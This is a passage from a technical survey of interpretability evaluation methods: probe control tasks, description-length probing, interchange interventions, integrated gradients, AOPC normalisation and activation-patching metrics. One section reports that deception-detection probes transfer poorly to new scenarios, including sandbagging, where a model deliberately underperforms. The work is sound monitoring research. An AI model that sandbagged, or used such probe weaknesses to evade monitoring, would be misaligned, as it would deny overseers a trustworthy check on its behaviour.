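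Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy. Newer studies adapt the control to the shortcuts in their own data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position.

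The study scores its probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The real labels gave a higher AUROC than the shuffled labels for all 50 probes at the main layers. The average difference was 0.284 in one open language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, and 0.263 in another, Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain the results.

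### Description length in place of accuracy

Cutting the data and shrinking the probe both require the researcher to decide by how much. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that accounts for the probe's effort. It is the number of bits that a sender who knows the labels needs to transmit them all to a receiver who has only the activations. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send.

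Probes with the same accuracy can need different numbers of bits to encode the correct tags. Suppose two probes tag every word correctly, but one gives the right tag a probability of 60% and the other 99%. Both have 100% accuracy, but the first needs 0.74 bits per word and the second about 0.014.

The receiver does not have the trained probe at the start, so its cost must count too. In the online code, the easier of two versions to implement, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block covers 0.1% of the data and uses a code that treats all K labels as equally likely. Both sides then train the same probe on what they have so far, use it to encode the next block, and retrain on the larger set. The blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100%. The total is

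description length = t₁ · log₂ K − sum over later blocks of log₂ p(labels of the block | activations, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. A probe that needs many examples makes poor predictions in the early blocks and pays for them. The measure thus builds in Zhang and Bowman's experiment with less data, at ten training-set sizes instead of three. The other version, the variational code, charges directly for the precision with which the sender must transmit the probe's weights.

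Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech control task on ELMo with a large MLP probe. On the first LSTM layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, while description length, measured with an online code, was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the context-free word vectors below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), which makes sense because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real one sometimes depends on the sentence. Description length was still greater for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten probes of different sizes and depths, accuracy on these word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

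The measure also separated the trained ELMo network from an untrained version, in which random matrices replaced all the weights above the word vectors. On the first layer, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, but encoding the labels took 192 kilobits and 294 kilobits respectively, a difference of about 50%. For named entities such as places, accuracies were 95.0% and 93.5%, and the code lengths were 27 and 35 kilobits. The online code was shorter for the trained network on all seven tasks and both layers. The variational code was also shorter for the trained network in 13 of 14 comparisons. The exception was the second layer on coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

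Description length also separated good layers more consistently than accuracy did. With one random seed, the probe scored 97.48% on ELMo's first layer and 97.31% on its second. With another, it scored 97.38% and 97.48%, so the ranking depended on the seed. The description lengths of the two layers stayed well apart across five seeds.

A short description length means that a probe can easily learn a property from the activations. The model may still not use that property, as Belinkov's objection to high probe scores implies.

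### Interchange interventions and untrained models

Causal abstraction tries to test directly whether a network uses the information it encodes. Researchers propose an algorithm that solves the task, look for where the network stores one of the algorithm's intermediate variables, and replace the stored value with one from another input. If the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

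*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple algorithm for IOI, the task of naming the indirect object. Its only intermediate variable records whether the first or the second person named is the one who acts. If the first person acts, the algorithm answers with the second name, and vice versa. In the earlier sentence about John and Mary, John buys the flowers, so the first person acts and the answer is "Mary". In "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul bought ice cream for ...", the second person acts. If we put the variable's value from the park sentence into the run on the flowers sentence, the algorithm answers "John".

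To do the same in the network, researchers need an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and reserves some of them for the variable. They convert the activations of both sentences, copy the reserved coordinates from the park sentence into the flowers sentence, convert the result back and let the network finish. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm:

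IIA = swaps where network and algorithm agree / all swaps tested

Guessing between two names gives 50%. Researchers train the map to maximize the agreement while keeping the network's weights fixed, then compute IIA on new examples. The map works much like a probe, and a flexible map, like a flexible probe, can compute answers itself.

Sutter and colleagues tested this with maps of different flexibility. The linear map could only rotate or reflect the activations, while the non-linear maps were reversible neural networks with up to ten layers. They applied the maps to Pythia, a family of open language models with snapshots saved throughout training, using sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learn the task. With a non-linear map, however, IIA was near 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, none of which can do the task. The two smallest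 models scored lower after full training than before it, the opposite of what one would expect from a measure of learned algorithms. On the largest model, which begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map reached near-perfect IIA at every snapshot. They repeated the experiment on five versions of this model with different random seeds. Most gave the same result, but they found no alignment for one.

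In a second experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether "(A and B) or (B and C)" is true, where each letter stands for a comparison of two inputs. "B and (A or C)" always gives the same output but uses different intermediate variables. They trained the network specifically to compute the first version, so the right algorithm was known. With a linear map on the network's second layer, IIA was essentially perfect for the first version and about 75% for the second, which correctly identified the algorithm. A non-linear map was flexible enough to bring both scores close to 100%, and at that ceiling IIA could no longer separate the right algorithm from the wrong one.

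### Why a flexible enough map always exists

Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for the same task, there is an alignment map that makes the two agree perfectly.

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs, so no information about the input disappears.
- At every layer, some activations exist that would lead to each possible answer.
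- The network is wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The argument is roughly that, because the activations identify the input, a flexible map can store enough information in the reserved coordinates to determine the variable's value. After a swap, the coordinates usually form a combination that no ordinary input produces, so the map can be defined to convert that combination back into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and the first guarantees that there are enough of them for all such combinations. The map then acts as a huge lookup table of the algorithm's answers, whatever the network itself computes.

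The last assumption means that the theorem does not cover untrained networks. The theorem needs it because the network and the algorithm must also agree when nobody intervenes. The evidence on untrained models is therefore experimental, and every test case in those experiments includes a swap, so the map could always supply the answer. Sutter and colleagues do prove that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, almost surely satisfies the second assumption when its weights are random.

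The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training can find the map. For an algorithm that copies the first input, IIA on a small network stayed around 50% even with the non-linear map. A map trained on 1,000 examples instead of 1.28 million agreed with the algorithm on over 99% of those examples. The map had enough capacity to memorise the small set but not the full one.

### Limiting the map

Sutter and colleagues discuss the obvious response, which is to restrict the map's complexity. Linear maps worked much better in their experiments. On the largest Pythia model, the linear map's IIA rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy. They recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to believe that the network stores the relevant variables linearly.

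They also explain that this doesn't settle the matter, because there is good evidence that models store some information non-linearly, such as the days of the week on a circle. A linear map could miss such variables, and a low IIA would then reflect the map's limits. In a small network that solved its task with over 99% accuracy, linear IIA fell sharply at the third layer for two algorithms, while non-linear IIA stayed near 100%. The variable could be gone by that layer or could have changed form. The non-linear result doesn't show which, because non-linear maps succeed almost everywhere. Linear maps may also give false positives, since their IIA sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps, and note that the debate about probe complexity was never resolved.

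In the main experiments, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test data, but the same names did. When Sutter and colleagues made the test stricter by using entirely different names, even the complex map no longer aligned the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the complex map still reached perfect IIA, and the linear map scored fairly high. Most of the false success had apparently depended on familiar names. This result covers only one task and one model, but it suggests that changing the test data can restore the difference between trained and untrained models without researchers having to decide how complex a map may be.

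### Deception probes on unfamiliar tests

Developers would like to use probes to monitor large models for deception. But if the honest and deceptive examples in the test data also differ in topic or style, a probe can separate them without detecting deception.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested probes on three scenarios outside their training data, two involving insider trading and one involving sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. New probes trained on examples from each scenario reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The transferred probes' gains over 0.5 were therefore 86%, 46% and 29% as large as the new probes' gains.

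The new probe's score of 0.869 on sandbagging shows that the model's activations do distinguish sandbagging from honest answers. The original probe scored low because it had learned a direction that worked on its training data but did not carry over to sandbagging. The high scores also call for caution, because each new probe was trained and tested on examples from the same scenario and may rely on features specific to it.

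*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that deception probes that had performed well in earlier work fail even in straightforward situations. Some respond to spurious correlations and raise false alarms on honest answers. A single improved probe for all types of deception raised AUROC by only 0.032, while matching a probe to each type raised it by 0.108, although the best matches were chosen after seeing the results. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that a similar gain is possible when developers know the type of deception in advance.

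The probes in that study learn from pairs of contrasting instructions, and the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance. Two research groups could therefore report very different scores for the same model mainly because they used different instructions.

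## Input attribution when the model is already certain

Input attribution methods score each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, by its contribution to the model's output. When the model is almost certain of its answer, some methods give a score of zero to the feature that decided the output. The usual tests of an attribution can also reflect the model's certainty more than the attribution's quality.

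### Gradients where the output is flat

A simple attribution score is the gradient, the change in the output per unit of change in one input feature, for a very small change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how it can fail in a network with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output, 1 − max(0, 1 − x), equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. The input accounts for all of the output's rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, because moving x to 1.99 or 2.01 doesn't change the output. Multiplying the gradient by the value of the input, a common variant, also gives zero.

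Sundararajan and colleagues use this failure to motivate a requirement they call sensitivity. If an input and a reference input differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score.

A classifier can saturate at the softmax or at the logit. As the probability p approaches 1, its slope with respect to the logit, p(1 − p), approaches zero. Computing attributions from the logit avoids this. But the logit can also stop responding to the input, as the output of the toy function does, and then switching from probabilities to logits does not help.

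### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues propose a method called integrated gradients. It requires a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. The researcher moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, computes the gradient at points along the way, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the distance between the feature's baseline value and its actual value:

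score of feature i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i over the points x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

F is the model's output and α is the share of the path covered so far. In the toy case with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the difference between the outputs at 0 and 2. In general, the scores of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

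A computer can only average over a limited number of points. With five points in the toy case (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), two of the five gradients are 1, so the score is 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, although a translation model needed up to 1,000. They advise checking whether the scores add up to the difference in output, and using more points if they don't.

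Integrated gradients reduces the problem of saturation but does not remove it. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to the logits of three image classifiers on 2,500 images. In Inception-v3, the logit completed 90% of its rise after 28% of the path, on average. The scores from the rest of the path add up to only a tenth of the total, because the method's scores must sum to the change in the logit (completeness). But they include many large positive and negative values that cancel out, and their overall magnitude was about 2.5 times that of the scores from the earlier, steep part.

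The flat part also added noise. Miglani and colleagues ranked pixels by their scores and compared the effects of deleting the top-ranked and bottom-ranked ones. A larger difference is better, and the steep part alone scored 0.284, the whole path 0.249 and the flat part 0.157. They recommend plotting the output along the path to see where it flattens before trusting the overall scores. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) proposes a path method that concentrates on the steep region, and gives an example where the gradients at 2% of the path alone explain the decision very well.

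### What the choice of baseline costs

A badly chosen baseline can bring back the original failure. If the baseline in the toy case is 1.5, the output is already 1 there and every gradient between 1.5 and x = 2 is zero, so the score is zero too. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. For text, they replace each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word in the model) with a vector of zeros. No real word has an all-zero embedding, but they argue that this baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

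Even when the baseline's output is near zero, the factor x_i − x′_i gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this with a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of 0, a patient's blood sugar of 0 gets no importance, although it would be fatal. Likewise, a black baseline gives no importance to the black parts of a killer whale.

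The article compares several alternative baselines for images. The valid image farthest from the original avoids matching values, but it doesn't represent missing information because it still reveals a lot about the original. A blurred copy tends to give higher scores to pixels that differ from their neighbours. With random noise, some pixels match the original by chance. Averaging over many random baselines reduces this problem, but the researcher must still choose which distribution to draw them from. Integrated gradients always scores a feature relative to a particular baseline, so a low score can mean that the feature hardly differs from that baseline.

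### Deletion tests and the area over the perturbation curve

The two deletion scores from DeYoung and colleagues, comprehensiveness (the fall in probability without the marked words) and sufficiency (the fall with only those words), both depend on how many words the researcher marks. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids this choice by averaging over several deletion levels. If p is the probability of the class the model predicted for the full text, the version for comprehensiveness is

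AOPC = average over all levels k of [p(full text) − p(text without the k highest-ranked words)]

DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Other researchers delete one word at a time until none are left. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also counts a step with nothing deleted, where the difference is zero. With five deletion levels, that limits the score to five sixths of the original probability, so even the maximum score depends on the version of the formula.

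A low AOPC does not show that an attribution is bad when the model is almost certain. Suppose two models classify a film review containing four negative words, and both have a logit difference of 8 in favour of "negative". In model A, each of the four words contributes 2 logits. In model B, the word "dull" contributes all 8. An accurate attribution gives all four words the same score for model A and ranks "dull" first for model B.

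| Negative words deleted | Model A, logit difference | Model A, probability | Model B, logit difference | Model B, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 99.97% | 8 | 99.97% |
| 1 | 6 | 99.75% | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 98.20% | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 88.08% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The AOPC, averaged over the four deletions, is 0.16 for model A and 0.50 for model B, although both attributions are correct. Model A would score 0.16 with any order of the four words. For model B, the worst possible order, with "dull" last, gives 0.12. A score of 0.16 is therefore the best possible for model A but close to the worst possible for model B.

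*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) computes AOPC from log probabilities instead of probabilities. This helps when probabilities are low, since a fall from 1% to 0.01% then counts as 4.6 instead of 0.0099. It hardly helps when the model is nearly certain. Deleting the first word lowers model A's log probability by only 0.002, even though it lowers the logit difference by a quarter.

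Weak models have the opposite problem. DeYoung and colleagues also scored random word orders, and concluded that orderings differ only marginally for models that perform poorly on their task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, their model got an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.471, about what guessing would achieve. Three attribution methods scored between 0.010 and 0.028 on comprehensiveness, and random orders scored 0.000. On e-SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the F1 score was 0.960. Comprehensiveness ranged from 0.105 to 0.437, compared with 0.081 for random orders. Low accuracy may not be the only reason for the difference, because the BoolQ model was also an older type and read much longer texts.

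### Each model has its own lowest and highest score

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the attainable scores differ even between simple functions with no saturation. Each of its four example functions has four inputs, all set to 1, and an output of 1. Deleting an input sets it to 0. In the last two functions, an expression in brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise.

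| Function | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The best order for the top function deletes x₄, x₂, x₁ and x₃. After each deletion, the output has fallen by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. The function below it depends mostly on x₃, so its output falls faster and the best average is 0.90. Deleting one input of a pair removes the whole term from the "and" function, but in the "or" function the other input preserves the term. A score of 0.60 is therefore the best possible for the "or" function and lower than any order could produce for the "and" function.

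Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest AOPC for each model and each text, and rescaling:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A raw score of 0.60 then becomes 0.40 for the top function, 0.45 for the one below it and 1 for the "or" function. A comprehensiveness value near 1 is good. Edin and colleagues compute sufficiency by deleting the lowest-ranked words first, so a sufficiency value near 0 is good.

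Finding the exact limits requires testing every order in which the words can be deleted. A text of 12 words has 479 million orders, so Edin and colleagues did this only for short texts. For longer ones they used beam search, which builds the orders one word at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step. For N words, it needs about B × N² runs of the model, compared with N for the plain AOPC. With B = 5 and 100 words, that is 50,000 runs instead of 100, which took about a minute on one A100 graphics processor for BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each. Edin and colleagues chose B by doubling it until the limits stopped changing. B = 5 was enough for four of the five datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news articles, needed 1,000. Researchers can reuse the limits for every attribution method they test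 on the same model and texts.

The experiments covered 12 language models, eight attribution methods, and five datasets of reviews, news articles and sentence pairs. On 339 short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be near the maximum for the first model and mediocre for the second.

Edin and colleagues then ranked the models by faithfulness, and the attribution methods within each model, both with and without normalisation. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

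| Longer texts from | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The largest changes were in the model rankings by sufficiency on Yelp and SST-2 and by comprehensiveness on AG-News. Without ties, a correlation of 0.47 means that about a quarter of all pairs swapped places, and 0.25 means that more than a third did. The evidence from AG-News and SNLI is weaker because only three of the 12 models were trained for each of those datasets. On SNLI, the model ranking by sufficiency did not change.

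Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model violates simplifying assumptions of the attribution methods, such as the assumption that words contribute independently.

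They consider normalisation unnecessary when researchers only rank attribution methods on a single model. This must be true for a single text, because rescaling preserves the order of the scores. Averages over many texts can still change order, since dividing by each text's own range gives more weight to texts with a narrow range, which is how the correlations for methods can fall below 1. In the extreme case of model A in the film review example, every order gives the same score, so the range is zero and the normalised score is undefined.

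Edin and colleagues recommend always normalising AOPC when comparing models, even if the models differ only in their random seed. They found 11 published studies that had compared AOPC across models, and say that the conclusions of these studies may need to be re-examined. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses AOPC to study how removing attention layers from language models affects the faithfulness of their explanations. Removing layers may also change how many words a model relies on, which would change the scores it can attain.

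### Comparing explanations with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, ask whether the words an explanation selects do better than the same number of randomly chosen words. They keep the top 20% of tokens, remove or replace the rest, and compute how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (score with selected words − score with empty input) / (score with full text − score with empty input)

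In their example, a model gives a 78% probability of "positive" to a sentence about a "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", 72% when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 50% for an empty input. The full sentence raises the probability by 0.28 over the empty input and the two words raise it by 0.22, so retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. They then repeat the test with 50 random sets of words. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%, while an explanation no better than chance would win about 50% of the time.

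The win rate avoids two problems of bounded scores, compression and small denominators. Compression doesn't affect it because only the order of the scores counts, and a small denominator doesn't distort it, provided the denominator is positive, because the explanation and the random sets share it. However, a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5, so Basu and Chakraborty also report effect sizes.

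The study tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets, using 500 examples from each. It computed attributions from gradients and from attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words. It also compared two interventions. The first deletes all the words outside the explanation. The second, retrieval infill, replaces them with passages from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that would give away the answer.

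The conclusion sometimes depended on the type of intervention. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill, a gap of 44 percentage points. For Qwen 2.5 on the same data, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. Most gaps were smaller than the 8 to 44 points that Basu and Chakraborty highlight. Among the 21 combinations of model and dataset with short texts, the median gap for attention was 1.7 points, and only six combinations had a gap of 8 points or more. On long film reviews, infill gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models, by up to 23 points. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review severely damages the input. They recommend reporting both results and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty.

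With deletion, explanations did worse than random words in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, with win rates below 50%. In 14 of these 18 cases the explanation came from gradients, which often rank function words at the start of a sentence highest. In the sentence about the gorgeous movie, the gradient picked "a" and lost to every random set. But 16 of the 18 win rates lie between 40% and 50%, and nine are within five points of 50%. The 95% confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty publish for other combinations extend up to 5.5 points either way, so many of these explanations may be about as good as random words rather than worse.

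A method can also have a high win rate on a model that can't do the task. GPT-2 answered 31% of the e-SNLI questions correctly with each of two prompts, while guessing among the three answers would get about 33%. Attention won 63.7% of its comparisons with one prompt and 95.5% with the other, and gradients won 14.7% and 24.0%. These results show which words affected GPT-2's output, but they can't show how it solves the task, because it wasn't solving it.

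### The objection that deletion creates unnatural inputs

A text with most of its words missing is unlike anything a model has seen in training. The model's output may change because the text has lost important information or because the input is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. They could not find an empirical test that separated the effects of altered data, a misbehaving model and a bad attribution method, so they turned to formal requirements such as sensitivity.

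A small experiment in *ICE* shows how large the effect can be. On 100 film-review sentences, attention's win rate for GPT-2 was 59.8% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted words, but about 13% when they replaced the words with placeholder tokens, which GPT-2 had not learned to handle.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 images and found that their ranking changed with the value used to replace deleted pixels. It proves that this happens even for linear models. For example, let f = 3x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 5, so x₂ appears more important. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 to x₁ changes the output by 1.5 on average, and adding it to x₂ changes the output by 0.5, so x₁ appears more important. Zeros therefore favour methods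 that multiply weights by input values, including integrated gradients, while noise favours methods that use the gradient alone.

Picard and colleagues wanted a replacement that removes information without making the image unnatural, and none of the existing ones they tested did both. With most of them, the classifier still confidently predicted some class when the image consisted entirely of replacement values. They propose generating, for each model, a replacement image that brings the activations in the model's second-to-last layer to zero, and report a better compromise between the two aims.

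### Training models to accept masked input

Another answer to the objection is to train the model on incomplete inputs. Earlier researchers deleted the important words from the training data and retrained the model. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it produces a different model from the one they wanted to explain. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposed training the model to handle inputs in which a special token replaces a fixed number of words.

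Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this to any number of words. While fine-tuning RoBERTa for a task, they masked a random share of each text, from 0% to 100%, in half of every training batch and left the other half intact. Across 16 datasets, accuracy on complete texts did not fall, although training took about twice as long. When every word was masked, ordinarily trained models did worse than always giving the most common answer, while models trained with masks did about as well or better. A statistical test on the models' activations found masked texts consistently compatible with the training data only in the models trained with masks. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it does not prove that an input is familiar.

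To score an explanation, Madsen and colleagues mask the tenth of the words it ranks as most important, recompute the attribution on the remaining text, mask the next tenth, and so on. Recomputing matters when words are redundant, because a word may become important only after its duplicate is masked. They compare the fall in performance with the fall from masking random words. An explanation scores 100% if masking the words it ranks highest immediately lowers performance to the level of a fully masked text.

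Some scores went far above 100%. On SST-2, a plain gradient method scored 40%, but a method that masks each word in turn and records whether the output rises or falls scored 171%. A method that distinguishes words for and against the answer can mask all the supporting words first, leaving the opposing ones to push the model towards the wrong answer. Performance then drops below its level on fully masked text, so 100% was not a true maximum. Edin and colleagues' search avoids this problem because it considers such orders when it looks for the highest score. However, they used ordinarily trained models, so their limits may partly reflect how the models react to unfamiliar inputs.

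Masked training makes incomplete texts familiar to the model, but it does not prevent saturation. If four words each contribute 2 logits, the model will still be almost certain without one of them.

It also requires access to the model's weights, as does *F-Fidelity* (2024), which also fine-tunes a model on altered inputs before testing explanations. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) test chat models with prompts instead. They ask the model which words it needs for its answer, replace those words with "REDACTED", and start a new conversation in which the prompt explains the marker and allows "unknown" as an answer. If the explanation is faithful, the model should no longer be able to classify the text. This test uses only the chosen answer, not its probability, so it cannot detect a drop in confidence that leaves the answer unchanged.

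## Activation patching measured in probabilities and in logits

Activation patching changes a model's internal activations instead of deleting words from its input. As with deletion, the experimenter has to choose which output quantity to measure, and in patching this choice can determine which components look important.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides activation patching into three runs. In the clean run, the model receives the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in" and outputs "Rome". In the patched run, it receives the Colosseum prompt again, with one component's activation copied from the clean run. The experimenter repeats the patched run for every other component of interest.

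To compare components, researchers usually normalise the result:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the output measure in that run, for example the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1.5 in the patched run. The normalised effect is 1.5/6, or 25%. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, the probabilities of "Paris" in the three runs are 95%, 5% and 18%, and the same formula gives a normalised effect of 15%.

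Now suppose a second component also adds 1.5 logits. Patching both brings the logit difference to 0 and the probability to 50%, a normalised effect of 50% on either scale. This equals the sum of the individual effects in logits, which are 25% each, but exceeds their sum in probabilities, where they are 15% each, so on the probability scale the two components appear to interact.

### How the measures behave near 0 and near 1

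The table shows what the same patch, worth 1.5 logits, does to four measures from three starting points, again with only two possible answers.

| Measure | Logit difference rises from −5 to −3.5 | From −0.5 to 1 | From 3.5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | +2.3 points | +35.4 points | +2.3 points |
| Log probability | +1.48 | +0.66 | +0.02 |
| Logit difference | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Chosen answer | Still wrong | Becomes right | Still right |

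Probability barely responds to changes in the logits when it is near 0 or 1, as in the earlier example of a 2-logit ablation. Log probability follows the logits closely when the probability is near 0 but goes flat when it is near 1. The direction of patching determines where the experiment starts. Corruption is meant to remove the right answer, so copying clean activations into a corrupted run starts near the floor, even if the model has perfect accuracy on clean prompts. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run often starts near the ceiling, where log probability is no better than probability.

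Heimersheim and Nanda warn that scoring only the model's chosen answer can make components that contribute to it look irrelevant and give all the credit to whichever one happens to change the answer. They prefer continuous measures for exploring a model and consider accuracy suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis.

They trust the logit difference most because every component in a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the logits are nearly a linear function of the final total. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore adds 1 to the logit difference on IOI, whatever the other components contribute, but its effect on the probability depends on all of them. The argument is weaker for components whose output depends on the outputs of earlier components.

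### Components that work against the correct answer

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. On IOI, GPT-2 small has heads called name movers that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. It also has two negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit.

Zhang and Nanda checked whether patching could find these two heads. They averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean of all heads. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping a name, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The threshold for detecting a negative head was −0.027. One of the negative heads had an effect of −0.022, so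 the test missed it.

Zhang and Nanda also tried a corruption that added random noise to the name's embedding, which left the correct name with a probability of 0.13. The probability then had more room to fall, and they could detect both heads with it. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005, and they could detect the heads only with the logit difference.

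Log probability has no lower limit, so it can also be used to detect a negative component in a corrupted run. A third option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from the clean one. Patching measured with KL divergence identified both negative heads with either corruption. Reversing the direction of patching turns the floor problem into a ceiling problem, since disabling a negative head raises the probability of the right answer. On IOI this probability has room to rise, because its average is far from 1 even in the clean run.

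### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

In 2022, Meng and colleagues proposed that language models recall facts mainly in the MLPs of their middle layers, while processing the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda repeated this kind of experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. The model answers 49% of them correctly, so its accuracy is far from both the floor and the ceiling.

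They corrupted the subject either by replacing it with a similar one, as with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, or by adding random noise to its embeddings. They then restored the clean MLP outputs at one token position, five neighbouring layers at a time, and moved this window through the model. To summarise where the effects were, they computed

ratio = summed effects at the last subject token / summed effects at the middle subject tokens

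with both sums running over all layers. A ratio above 1 means that the last token appears more important.

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

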